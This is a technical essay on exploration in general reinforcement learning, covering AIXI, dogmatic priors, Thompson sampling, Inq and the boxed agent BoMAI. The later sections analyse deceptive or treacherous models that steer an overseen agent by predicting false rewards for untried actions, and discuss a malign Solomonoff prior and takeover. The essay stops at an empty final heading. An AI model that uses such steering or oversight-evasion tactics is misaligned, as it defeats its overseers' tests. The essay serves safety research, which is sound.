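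Conservative and liberal agents differ in how long they keep a model, and this also matters in Markov decision processes. Most optimistic algorithms for long-run average reward keep a policy until they have doubled their visits to some state-action pair. If the agent has already made 1,000 visits to every pair its policy uses, it must follow the policy for at least 1,000 more steps, even if it is clear early on that the policy is bad. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, show that this rule makes periods of bad play grow longer as learning continues. Regret grows in proportion to the time since such a period began. They replace the doubling rule with one that lets the agent drop a policy sooner. Regret within a bad period then grows only logarithmically, and the guarantees on total regret remain mostly intact.

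## Proofs and counterexamples on understating models

The proofs for optimistic agents limit how much reward a remaining model can predict, but they allow it to be wrong about everything the agent does not do. Suppose a model $\nu$ agrees with the true environment $\mu$ about the results of every action the agent takes. At each step the probabilities that the two models give to the history shrink by the same factor, so

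$$\frac{\nu(h_t)}{\mu(h_t)}=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\nu(o_k r_k\mid h_{k-1},a_k)}{\mu(o_k r_k\mid h_{k-1},a_k)}=1\qquad\text{for every }t.$$

A likelihood test therefore keeps $\nu$ for as long as it keeps $\mu$, and only a different action could separate them.

A model can even survive a few direct tests. Suppose action b gives reward 1 with probability 0.9 and reward 0 otherwise, while $\nu$ assigns reward 1 a probability of only 0.1. Each reward of 1 from b divides the ratio by 9. After two such rewards the ratio is 1/81, which is still above a threshold of $z=0.01$. A third would reduce it to 1/729 and remove the model. An agent that tries b twice and then always chooses another action never removes $\nu$.

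A surviving model that understates rewards harms the agent only if it changes what the agent does. While $\mu$ is in the plausible set, such a model can determine an optimistic agent's choice only if it predicts at least the best attainable value for some other policy, and the agent then tests that prediction by acting on it. A Bayes-mixture agent instead averages over all surviving models, weighting each by its posterior probability, however little reward it predicts.

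### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI, the Bayes-mixture agent over all computable environments, was weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its average shortfall would shrink to zero. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* reports his result that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior meets even this weak standard in all computable environments, because AIXI eventually stops exploring.

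A family of environments adapted from the same paper illustrates the problem. The agent has two actions, up and down. In the plain environment, up always gives a reward of 0.5 and down gives 0. For every step $T$, there is also a variant that is identical to the plain environment until step $T$. After that, the first 28 downs in an unbroken run still give 0, but the 29th and every later one give 1.

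With $\gamma=0.99$ and values multiplied by $1-\gamma$, a steady reward of 0.5 has the value 0.5. A run of downs is worth about 0.75 if it unlocks the reward and about 0.37 if the agent has to return to up after 29 steps without reward. The run is worthwhile only if the agent thinks the chance of unlocking the reward is about one third or more, so the variants that are already open must together have at least half the probability of the plain environment.

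A failed run refutes all of those variants. If the plain environment has a prior of 0.1, each failed run rules out variants with a combined prior of at least 0.05. All the variants together have a prior of only 0.9, so the agent makes at most 18 failed runs. This ignores the value of a failed run for planning later ones, which affects the count but not the outcome. If the true environment is a variant that opens after the last run, the agent plays up forever and gets 0.5 instead of about 0.75. The shortfall never shrinks, so the agent fails the weak standard.

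*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* also constructs an agent that meets the weak standard in deterministic computable environments. The agent has a list of models and plans with the first one that fits the history. At step $k$ it also starts, with probability $1/k$, a burst of random actions that lasts about $\log k$ steps. If the current model leads to worse behaviour than the true model would, some burst will eventually, by chance, follow the better policy for long enough to refute the current model. Bursts take up only about 100 of the first million steps.

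This guarantee has little bearing on any realistic period. In the example with up and down, no burst is long enough to unlock the reward until after step $10^{12}$, and even then only one burst in 537 million would consist of 29 downs. The result also depends on the discount function. For some discount functions that make an agent look further ahead in proportion to its age, no agent meets the weak standard.

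### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's result leaves open how badly a Bayes-mixture agent can behave. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the wrong prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy. They take a computable policy $\pi$ and an ordinary mixture $\xi$ over all computable environments. From these they build a model $\nu$ that makes the same predictions as $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever deviates, $\nu$ predicts a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The agent's new prior combines the two:

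$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The weights add up to less than 1, which their definitions allow. While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts give its history the same probability, so the posterior weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$.

With values again scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a deviation is worth nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ on average. Following $\pi$ is worth $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ under both. The agent therefore obeys at every history where

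$$V^\pi_\xi(h)>\varepsilon,$$

and it obeys forever if this holds at every history it meets. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the threat has 99% of the weight. The agent would stay with a policy worth 0.011 even if another action led to a reward of 1 at every step.

The condition concerns the value the agent expects, which can differ from the value it receives. But a Bayes-mixture agent's prediction of its own policy's value converges to the true value. If $\pi$ yields almost no reward, the expected value can fall below $\varepsilon$, and the agent then expects to lose little by deviating.

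A threat lasts only if the model that contains it matches what the agent experiences. Suppose a cruder model predicts a reward of exactly 0.01 for obeying and 0 for anything else. If the agent obeys and receives 0.3, that reward refutes the model and removes the threat. Leike and Hutter's model avoids this because it copies all of $\xi$'s predictions along the policy $\pi$. For the same reason, making the agent try many actions during a training period would not remove every threat. A model would survive if its threat applied only to an action the agent had not tried, or to a deviation after training ended.

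Because the threat is permanent, patience also no longer helps. In the earlier example with three actions, a Bayes-mixture agent with $\gamma=0.9$ would try b unless the understating model had probability above five sixths, because it could return to c if b disappointed. Now suppose the model predicts that trying b even once ends all reward. If the model has probability $w$, trying b is worth $0.9(1-w)$ per step, while c is worth 0.6. The agent refuses to try b once $w$ exceeds one third, whatever its discount factor.

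Leike and Hutter describe the effects of a dogmatic prior in simpler problems. Such a prior can keep AIXI on any slot machine with a nonzero expected payout. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can hold AIXI to a policy that gets every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. But an agent that cares only about the next reward predicts bits well, because no later punishment can deter it. Bayes-mixture agents also become optimal in Markov decision processes where every state stays reachable, if they look further and further ahead.

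The importance of this result depends on how likely anyone is to use such a prior. AIXI's prior favours environments with short programs, and program length depends on the programming language. A dogmatic prior therefore needs a language in which a strange environment has a short program. Leike and Hutter consider such languages unnatural but found no formal test that excludes them. One candidate test requires that programs in an ordinary language need only a short prefix to run in the new one. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ that prefix is at most 7 bits, so the language behind the dogmatic prior passes easily.

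An optimistic agent ignores these weights. If the true model is in its set and predicts more reward for deviating, the agent deviates, even if the threat has 99% of the probability. But if the threat is real, the agent ends up in hell because it acted on a possibility with only 1% probability.

### How an optimistic agent loses the true model

An optimistic agent is safe from understatements only while its set contains the true model or another that is favourable enough. The set can lack such a model from the start. Suppose action b, like a skill that takes practice, gives no reward on the first three tries and 0.9 on every later one, while action c always gives 0.6. At $\gamma=0.9$, persisting with b is worth about 6.6 and c is worth 6. But all the agent's models assume that an action always gives the same reward. The agent tries b once, receives nothing, and refutes every model that predicts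 more. The remaining models all wrongly predict that b will always give 0, so the agent settles on c.

Bad luck can also remove the true model. Take again the action b, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and an understating model in which that probability is 0.1. A second action, c, gives a certain reward of 0.6, and the agent begins with only these two models, the true one and the understating one. Each failure of b multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of the understating model by 9, and each success divides it by 9. With $z=0.01$, the agent drops the true model once failures outnumber successes by three, which happens in about one run in 730. With a higher threshold of $z=0.2$, the agent drops it if the first try fails, which happens in one run in ten.

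After such a run, only the understating model is left, so the agent settles on c and loses 0.3 per step on average. Letting the agent readmit models whose likelihood recovers would not help, because the likelihoods change only when it tries b, which it no longer does.

A designer may also discard models because there are too many to keep. Suppose the true model in the three-action example has a prior of 0.005, the understating one 0.895 and the overstating one 0.1, and the agent drops every model with a probability below 1%. It discards the true model, tries c because of the overstating model, refutes that model, and stays with c. Waiting for evidence before pruning would not help, because after c has yielded 0.6 the true model's posterior probability is still only about 0.0056, and trying c again will never raise it. An optimistic agent that kept every model would have found b on its second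 step.

Limits on computing can have the same effect even when the agent has the correct model. Suppose the agent with the actions up and down simulates each model for only 20 steps. The first reward from down comes on step 29, so the simulation never reaches it. The agent chooses up, just as it would if the model predicted no reward from down. Adding better models would not correct this understatement, because it comes from the planning.

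### Information from inferior actions

Optimism can lose reward even when the set contains the true model and the agent plans perfectly. An optimistic agent never takes an action that it knows to be inferior, even if that action would show it which of the others is best. For example, an agent may face ten levers, only one of which gives reward, and a sign that identifies it. Reading the sign takes one step and gives no reward. For each lever, one model predicts a reward of 1 at every step, so the optimistic agent always prefers pulling a lever to reading the sign. It may pull nine wrong levers before it finds the right one. At $\gamma=0.9$, a Bayes-mixture agent that thinks all ten models equally likely reads the sign, because it values reading at 9 and pulling the levers in turn at about 6.5.

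Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism*, proved that this weakness can make optimism arbitrarily inefficient in a linear bandit. Each action in a linear bandit is a vector, and its expected reward is the inner product of that vector with an unknown vector $\theta$ that all the actions share. Each noisy reward therefore also carries information about the other actions. In one of their examples $\theta$ is $(1,0)$. With numbers filled in, the actions are:

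| Action | Vector | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) | 0 |
| $x_3$ | (0.99, 0.02) | 0.99 |

The agent has to find out whether $x_3$ is better than $x_1$, which it would be if the second component of $\theta$ were more than half the first. It can play $x_3$ and try to detect a difference of 0.01 despite the noise. Over $n$ plays, this takes about $20{,}000\ln n$ trials, each adding 0.01 to the regret, for a total of about $200\ln n$. Or it can play $x_2$, which measures the second component directly. Each trial adds 1 to the regret, but about $8\ln n$ trials are enough, so the total is about $8\ln n$. Over a million plays, the regret is roughly 110 from testing with $x_2$ and 2,760 from testing with $x_3$.

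An optimistic agent stops playing $x_2$ once the upper confidence bound on its reward falls below 1, which rules it out as the best action. For the proof, Lattimore and Szepesvári set $x_3$ to $(1-\varepsilon,\,8c\varepsilon)$, where $c$ is a constant that sets the size of the confidence region. With $c=2$, an optimistic agent plays $x_2$ at most about $8\ln n$ times, while an efficient agent would play it $512\ln n$ times. The optimistic agent must get the missing information from $x_3$, at a regret of order $\ln n/\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this regret grows without limit, while the efficient agent's regret stays the same.

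The agent is right about the reward of $x_2$, so it understates nothing, and it still ends up playing the best action almost all the time. During learning, it loses a constant factor, which can be very large. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that optimism is close to optimal when algorithms are judged by their worst case over all problems. They also call their own optimal strategy "extraordinarily naive" and say their analysis is far from showing that it is optimal over a finite number of plays.

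Later simulations suggest that the weakness also appears in finite runs. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) compares several algorithms on this example, with $x_3$ at $(1-\varepsilon,2\varepsilon)$. The paper's own algorithms, whose index resembles a ratio of regret to information, had much lower regret than the optimistic LinUCB. One of them did about as well as a method designed to weigh information against regret.

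### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling tests low predictions without favouring high ones. The agent draws a model at random according to the posterior probabilities, follows the policy that is best in that model for a while, and then draws again. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), the agent keeps each model until only a small fraction of the discounted future remains. For a fraction of 1%, this takes 44 steps at $\gamma=0.9$.

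*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains intuitively why this works. If the agent draws a model whose best policy is also good in reality, it receives more reward than the understating models predict and learns that they are wrong. The posterior probability of the true model does not shrink to zero, so such draws keep happening. In the three-action example, once the agent has refuted the overstating model, each draw has a one-in-three chance of being the true model. With 44 steps per draw, the agent spends 88 steps on c on average before it tries b, and loses about 26 in reward, compared with 0.3 for the optimistic agent. Thompson sampling would compare far worse if the true model had a prior of one in a million, because the agent would then need about a million draws.

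Leike and colleagues prove that the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable set of environments that contains the true one. Its expected shortfall goes to zero, so a large shortfall at any given late step becomes very unlikely. The weak standard instead limits the share of time the agent spends on serious mistakes, and neither property implies the other in general. Leike and colleagues leave open whether Thompson sampling meets the weak standard, although Cohen and colleagues cite them as showing that it does, and *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) repeats the claim.

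Thompson sampling does not meet the strong standard. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* gives an example in which a better path may open at some unknown time. The agent has to keep checking for it, and each check lowers the value of its behaviour by a fixed amount. The checks become rarer but never stop, so the value never settles at the optimum. Thompson sampling also fails on Lattimore and Szepesvári's example. Once the agent is fairly sure that $x_2$ is inferior, it almost never draws a model in which $x_2$ is best, so it stops collecting the information it needs.

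### Inq

Inq, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner of Cohen and colleagues, meets the strong standard by exploring for information. Most of the time it acts as a Bayes-mixture agent. It also considers expeditions, which are plans of $m$ steps chosen to teach it as much as possible. It measures what it learns by how far its posterior probabilities move (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new ones to the old, with the new ones as weights). At each step, the probability that it follows a given expedition is

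$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\times\text{expected information gain}\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1, and the second makes exploration die out when there is nothing left to learn.

After c has given a reward of 0.6 in the three-action example, trying b would distinguish the true model from the understating one. The expected information gain is about 0.64 nats. With $\eta=1$, one-step expeditions alone give Inq a probability of one half of trying b at each step. Once it has tried b, no uncertainty remains and it stops exploring.

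The general proof has the same structure. When the prior has finite entropy, Inq can gain only a finite amount of information, so its total exploration probability goes to zero. Inq keeps some chance of starting each expedition while that expedition is still informative, so its predictions for the next $m$ steps become accurate for every plan of action, including plans it rarely follows. For an agent that looks only a bounded distance ahead, this accuracy is enough for its value to converge to the optimum with probability 1. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent that looks further and further ahead could achieve this convergence in all computable environments.

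Even with a proof in the limit, delays can again be enormous, because Inq decides afresh at every step whether to continue an expedition. In the example with 29 downs, suppose Inq gives the hidden reward a probability of 0.5%, too little for it to choose down for the expected reward. In a fresh attempt with $j$ downs still to go, it continues with probability at most $1/j$, so its chance of completing all 29 is at most $1/29!$, or less than one in $10^{30}$. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because an agent that committed to long expeditions would keep suffering large drops in value.

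Inq is not computable for the set of all computable environments, but Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation in grid worlds with one hidden reward dispenser. It did about as well as Thompson sampling on a 10-by-10 grid and better on a 20-by-20 grid. They attribute the difference to the six-step planning limit. When Thompson sampling drew a model that put the dispenser out of reach, it moved at random, while Inq still had a reason to visit new cells.

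Both agents can escape a dogmatic prior. If the threat has 99% of the probability and the truth 1%, Thompson sampling picks the truth once in a hundred draws on average, and Inq's one-step expeditions alone give it about a 5.6% chance of deviating at each step. But if the threat is real, both agents reach hell just as quickly, and both still count as asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for Thompson sampling, that its regret grows more slowly than time. They assume some conditions on the discounting, and also that the agent can always recover most of the value it has lost, which rules out hell.

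## A constructed deceiver that reports rewards selectively

A dogmatic prior keeps an agent on one policy by predicting hell for every departure from it. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described a model that can steer an agent without any threat, by predicting no reward for actions that nobody will try. He was objecting to BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a theoretical agent that Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed to have no reason to seek power (*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, 2019).

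### An agent in a sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by displaying text on a screen, and the operator types in the observations and rewards. It operates in episodes with a fixed number of steps and maximizes only the current episode's reward. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps bring a reward of 0. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through an operator who has left the room, and by then it has received every reward it was planning for. Power over the outside world therefore doesn't help it, as long as its model of the world represents this correctly.

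BoMAI is a most-probable-model agent that chooses its model afresh at the start of each episode, but it sometimes hands over control. A human explorer, who is a different person from the operator, takes over some episodes and chooses every action in them. The probability that she takes over is

$$p_{\text{exp}}=\min\{1,\;\eta\times\text{expected information gain}\}.$$

BoMAI measures information gain as Inq does, but it also counts what it would learn about the explorer's own policy. It calculates the gain with all its models, weighted by probability, although it plans with only one.

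In the discussion of his post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), which introduced the paper, Cohen explained that the explorer is human because an agent that sought out information by itself would be unsafe. It would want to try even killing everyone, in case that brought reward.

The explorer's help becomes rare. Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of the exploration probabilities have a finite expected sum. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, and the information it expects from an episode is at least the exploration probability times the gain from exploring. The probability is proportional to that gain, so each episode is expected to reduce uncertainty by at least an amount proportional to the probability squared. A probability of $1/i$ in episode $i$ would keep the sum finite. The explorer would then control about 14 of the first million episodes, but she would never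 stop completely.

If the true environment and the explorer's true policy are among the candidates, the most probable model's predictions converge to the truth for the actions BoMAI takes and those the explorer would take. BoMAI therefore eventually earns at least as much reward as the explorer. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better than any human, but they have not proved more than this. Their convergence theorems don't cover actions that neither BoMAI nor the explorer would take.

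### A model that promises too much

The paper's example of a dangerous model, $\nu^\dagger$, overstates rewards. It predicts that the reward for a step will be whatever number the computer's memory holds for that step a year later. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, this is the number the operator typed in, so $\nu^\dagger$ makes the same predictions as the true model. But it gives the highest value to a plan in which someone outside overwrites the memory with maximum rewards. If $\nu^\dagger$ were the most probable model, BoMAI would pursue such a plan.

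Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that BoMAI could act on the plan only a finite number of times. Each time it does, $\nu^\dagger$ predicts a different reward from the true model, and the reward the operator actually enters lowers the probability of $\nu^\dagger$. Models that overstate rewards are usually refuted this way. The argument assumes that the memory stays intact, since a successful overwrite would leave a record that agrees with $\nu^\dagger$. Cohen answered that he wanted a proof of safety that did not rely on dangerous behaviour in the meantime.

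Christiano added that a bogus model can be right on-policy and still do harm by assigning lower rewards off-policy, but that exploration limits this harm. The model cannot discourage exploration if it is also right about what the explorer would do, and if it is wrong about that, an exploratory episode will eventually test it.

### Shah's model

Shah's model passes both of Christiano's tests. Let $A_E$ be the set of actions that the explorer might take, let $a_E^*$ be the best of them, and let $r(a)$ be the true reward of action $a$. The model has a target action $a^\dagger$, which it is built to make BoMAI choose. In its simplest form it predicts

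$$r_\nu(a)=\begin{cases}r(a)&\text{if }a\in A_E\text{ or }a=a^\dagger,\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad\text{where }r(a^\dagger)\ge r(a_E^*).$$

Shah allowed the model to predict any reward for the remaining actions, as long as its prediction for the action it rates highest is true. Zero is the simplest choice. Here is an example with five actions and one action per episode:

| Action | True reward | Predicted reward |
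|---|---|---|
| d (explorer might take it) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| e (explorer's best) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| f (target) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| g | 0.9 | 0 |
| h | 0.3 | 0 |

If this model is the most probable one, BoMAI chooses f and receives 0.7, as predicted. In an exploratory episode the explorer takes d or e, and the prediction is again correct. Only g and h could show that the model is wrong, and neither BoMAI nor the explorer takes them. The model therefore keeps whatever lead its prior gave it over the true model. Each time BoMAI chooses f, it receives 0.2 less than it would from g.

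The same model could not make BoMAI choose h. It would have to either predict more than 0.6 for h, which BoMAI would refute by taking h and receiving 0.3, or predict less than 0.3 for both d and e, which the explorer would refute. The target must therefore yield at least as much reward as the explorer's best action. Any action that does can be the target, provided it wins the tie if the two rewards are equal. The model can also have a different target in each episode.

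The explorer ensures that BoMAI does at least as well as she does, as the theorem states, but she does not limit which of the many good actions it takes. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking BoMAI for a cancer research agenda and rewarding it according to how plausible an expert finds the answer. Suppose the explorer's best agenda would earn the maximum reward of 1, and so would thousands of others. Shah's model could predict 0 for all of these except the explorer's and one other, chosen for what would happen if somebody carried it out. BoMAI would then lose no reward by following the model. The harm would come from effects that the reward does not measure, whereas the understatements in the earlier examples did harm by reducing the agent's reward.

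The protection that exploration provides also weakens quickly as an action becomes rarer. Suppose the explorer takes g in 1% of her episodes, and BoMAI knows this. Shah's model has a probability of 99% and the truth 1%. An exploratory episode can distinguish them only if she takes g, so the expected information gain is 1% of 0.056 nats. With $\eta=1$, she controls about one episode in 1,800 and takes g in 1% of those, so BoMAI waits about 180,000 episodes on average for the test. If she took g in 10% of her episodes, the wait would be about 1,800. The wait grows with the inverse square of the frequency because, when g is rarer, exploratory episodes are both less frequent and less likely to include it.

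### Cohen's reply

Cohen replied that Shah had described a family of models, one for each way of choosing the target. He divided them by whether they were *benign*, which in the paper means that a model's predicted rewards do not depend on any outside events that depend on the episode's actions. If a model chooses its target for the target's effects outside the room, its predictions depend on those effects, so it is not benign and the paper's Assumption 2 rules it out. A model that chooses its target in any other way is benign.

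Shah at first doubted that his model fell under the assumption. Its predictions were true except for the zeros, and the zeros did not seem to depend on outside events as the predictions of $\nu^\dagger$ did. He suggested that Cohen was thinking of models that give BoMAI bad incentives, whereas in his example the model itself had the bad goal and used BoMAI to pursue it. After Cohen's reply, he withdrew the doubt and accepted that the non-benign versions belong to the class the assumption covers. This classification helps only if Assumption 2 is true.

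In the 2019 paper, the operator leaves through an antechamber, where with some fixed probability he must take a drug that makes him forget the episode. A model like $\nu^\dagger$ has to simulate what happens outside after the episode, so it must guess whether he will take the drug, and discard some of its work if the guess is wrong. Cohen and colleagues assume (Assumption 2) that each wrong guess adds at least a fixed number of computation steps to what the fastest benign model needs. If the drug has a probability of one half and a wrong guess wastes 100 steps, the model takes on average at least 50 more steps per episode than the fastest benign model.

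The prior penalizes that delay by multiplying a model's weight by a factor $\beta$, below 1, for every computation step the model needs per episode. With $\beta=0.9$, needing 50 extra steps divides a model's weight by about 190. If the penalty is strong enough, then after some point BoMAI's most probable model is always benign.

Shah thought the assumption was probably reasonable for actions whose outside effects a model keeps simulating, but he pointed out that his model could also save computation. An honest model has to work out the reward of every action it receives, while Shah's can immediately return zero for an action that does not serve its goal and that the explorer would not take. If this saved more time than the wrong guesses wasted, the prior would favour the deceptive model over the honest one. With $\beta=0.9$, a net saving of 50 steps would multiply the deceptive model's relative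 weight by about 190. Shah saw this as using general intelligence to discard unpromising actions quickly, with the drawback that the model has a bad goal.

Cohen answered that only on-policy computation counts. The prior penalizes a model for the steps it needs on the actions that BoMAI and the explorer actually take. An honest model does no computation on g if nobody takes g, so Shah's model saves nothing by skipping it. Shah's model still has to check whether each action is the target, and that computation does count. This seems to remove the saving that Shah described, but it leaves open whether a program with goals of its own could be faster or simpler on the actions actually taken.

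A benign model in this family picks its target by some rule unrelated to the outside world, such as the alphabetical order of the texts. The rule serves no harmful purpose, and the paper argues that power over the world is unlikely to arise by chance when nothing selects for it. But the model can still predict 0 for g forever. If it is the most probable model, BoMAI may never do better than the explorer, though its designers expected it to far surpass her.

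### What replaced the assumption

The version published at AAAI, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020), drops the amnesia drug and the argument about wasted computation. Its prior penalizes models for the memory they use instead of the time they take. Under the new Assumption 2, Space Requirements, any model that is accurate on-policy from some point on but is not benign uses more memory than the true environment's model.

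The proof then has two steps. As the memory penalty becomes more severe, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on models that need no more memory than the true one approaches 1. By assumption, every accurate model within that memory limit is benign. Any fixed penalty leaves some chance of failure, so Cohen and colleagues call the agent "probably asymptotically unambitious".

Shah's argument about time no longer applies after this change, because a faster model gets no advantage from its speed. But the assumption is now almost a direct statement that models like the harmful versions of Shah's are too large. The intuition is that a model of the room and the outside world needs more memory than a model that covers less. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues found that among programs with above-median scores on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning tasks, memory use rose with the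 size of the environment. They present this as a proof of concept. It supports the link between memory and the size of what a program models, but none of those programs was meant to steer an agent, and whether deception itself takes extra memory remains untested.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) keeps the same planning and exploration rules. BoMAI still acts on a single model, and predictions about actions that neither BoMAI nor the explorer would take still go untested.

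### The risk of relying on one model

A narrow lead in probability is enough for a deceptive model to fully determine BoMAI's plans. In the example with five actions, BoMAI would plan with Shah's model at 50.1% even if the true model had a probability of 49.9% and correctly predicted 0.9 for g.

Relying on one model also makes an agent slow to learn from its mistakes, even when every mistake is visible. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the true model has a prior of one in a thousand. An agent that predicts by majority vote, with each model's vote weighted by its probability, can be wrong at most nine times. Each error rules out models with at least half the total weight, so the true model's share at least doubles, and ten doublings would take it above 1. An agent that trusts only the most probable model can be wrong 999 times, because there may be 999 false models as probable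 as the true one and each error may rule out only one of them. If the true model has a prior of one in a million, the limits are 19 errors for the vote and 999,999 for the single model. In general, the limit for the vote grows with the logarithm of $1/w_\mu$, where $w_\mu$ is the prior of the true model, while the limit for the single model grows with $1/w_\mu$.

Christiano later gave an example in which even an agent that consults several models needs a number of human answers proportional to $1/w_\mu$. The example came from a discussion with Cohen about an algorithm that imitates a human and asks the human for help when its leading models disagree. In the example, there are $N$ equally likely models of the human, only one of them correct, and $N$ decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all $N-1$ false models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others,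 a single false model fails to predict the right action, and the rest predict it.

With $N=1{,}000$, the agent sees 999 models disagree with one on the first decision it faces. The 999 are usually right, but on one decision they are all wrong, and the agent doesn't know which decision that is, so it has to ask the human every time. Asking lets it discard some of the false models, so the later decisions are not exactly alike, but Cohen agreed with the conclusion. He also agreed that the errors of an agent that uses only the most probable model can grow as the inverse of the truth's prior, whereas those of an agent that uses the full mixture grow as the logarithm of that inverse.

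Cohen doubted that real models would be so well spread out. He thought that if the first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the false models with a higher prior than the truth would get it wrong, and the agent would discard them together. Errors would then follow the logarithm as long as false models kept failing in large groups. Treacherous models, which predict well until a false prediction would serve their goals, might also fail together, because they would tend to choose the same important moments. Christiano replied that a competent treacherous model would avoid moments when many others were likely to fail, since the agent would probably ask the human then.

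These limits apply only to observable errors. A treacherous model of a human is exposed the first time the human's answer contradicts it, but Shah's model can be wrong about g in every episode without losing any probability. Averaging over models doesn't expose the error either if the agent plans only one episode at a time. When the truth and Shah's model are equally likely, the mixture values g at 0.45 and f at 0.7, so the agent chooses f.

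A mixture does better if there are many deceptive models with different targets. Suppose there are ten, each as probable as the true model, and each predicts 0 for the other nine targets. Only two of the eleven models then predict any given target's reward correctly, so its expected reward is at most about 0.18. All eleven predict a reward of 0.6 for e, so an agent that uses the mixture chooses e. An agent that follows one of the ten would take that model's target.

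Cohen saw the opposite danger in a mixture, where models with compatible goals can combine their probability. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, he guessed that a group of them with a tenth or even a fiftieth of the total probability could take over the world. Models can't combine their probability if the agent follows only one of them. Christiano did not think this helped much, because many models would have nearly the same probability, so picking the top one would be much like drawing at random from the prior.

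### Why anyone expects such models

Shah's model could already be on BoMAI's list without anyone deliberately adding it, because the list includes an enormous range of programs. It might also have a high prior. Christiano's argument for this concerns the Solomonoff prior, which gives each program a weight that halves with every additional bit of its length, however long the program takes to run.

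The essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that a very short program can simulate a universe with simple laws, where intelligent beings may evolve. These beings may work out that another universe uses the Solomonoff prior to make important decisions, and that a short program could read its output from a particular place in their own universe. If they control what happens in that place, they control the program's predictions. They would first predict the other universe accurately, so that the program keeps its weight, and then change a prediction when a decision matters to them.

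The essay estimates that such a universe, with its starting state and a rule for reading the output, takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes to describe. It bases this on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with very simple rules, for which the total might be about 16 bytes. By comparison, describing the observations that lead up to an important decision takes perhaps a million bytes.

The beings also have an advantage over a general-purpose predictor, because they can ignore universes they don't want to influence. If only one universe in a million to a billion interests them, they can give it a million to a billion times the weight. If only one decision in a thousand matters, they gain another factor of 1,000. Together these factors are worth about 30 to 40 bits of program length. These figures are rough guesses, and nobody has found such a program. With an agent like BoMAI, the beings could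 predict every observed reward correctly and still steer the agent with false predictions about actions nobody takes.

In his later discussion with Christiano, Cohen objected that a program that predicts honestly and later deceives must be longer than one that only predicts honestly. A treacherous model has to compute the truth and also decide when to depart from it, so the part that computes the truth should be simpler by itself. Christiano answered that a part is not always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a longer one and run it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* adds that the simulated beings arrive at the deception by their own reasoning, so nobody has to write it into the program.

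Running time is a more serious obstacle under priors that penalize slow programs. A program has to simulate a great deal of history before intelligent life appears, and the beings then have to simulate us. They might decide that this takes too much computation for the influence they would gain. Cohen was 75% confident that simulating a universe with life would make a model extremely slow. He also argued that a program that directly ran any prediction method the beings invented would be faster than one that simulated the beings first.

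Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, replied that the direct program might be much longer. An exact physical simulation of the operator might take impractically long to run, and a shortcut might need a long description. If the penalty for time was weak, a short program containing an intelligence that discovers the shortcut could then have a higher prior than the direct program. Cohen proposed starting with a very strong penalty and relaxing it gradually, so that the first models would be too crude to be either useful or dangerous.

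According to the essay, beings that push in different directions might not cancel each other out, because one simple universe may outweigh the rest for a given decision. Even a hundred equally influential universes could take turns, if each intervened with a probability of 1%.

In the later discussion, Cohen and Christiano still disagreed about whether a treacherous model is shorter than an honest one. Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter. Christiano thought that simple universes with intelligent inhabitants would clearly win this comparison in the limit, and probably also among smaller models, though he wanted someone to study that case more carefully. If models are a trillion bits long, he would not be surprised if the honest one were 100 bits longer than a treacherous one. One could then pad the treacherous model with useless bits in about $2^{100}$ (roughly $10^{30}$)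 ways, and every version would still be at least as probable as the honest model. If these versions all failed at different times, an agent that followed the most probable model could make $10^{30}$ errors before it reached the honest one. An agent that took a weighted vote would make at most about 100 more errors because of the 100-bit difference.

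## What optimism gains and costs against a deceptive model

BoMAI can follow Shah's model forever because it plans with only the most probable model. An optimistic agent would consider the predictions of every plausible model. We can derive how it would behave from Shah's definition and Sunehag and Hutter's decision rule, but the result is not a theorem in either source.

### Shah's model and the optimistic agent

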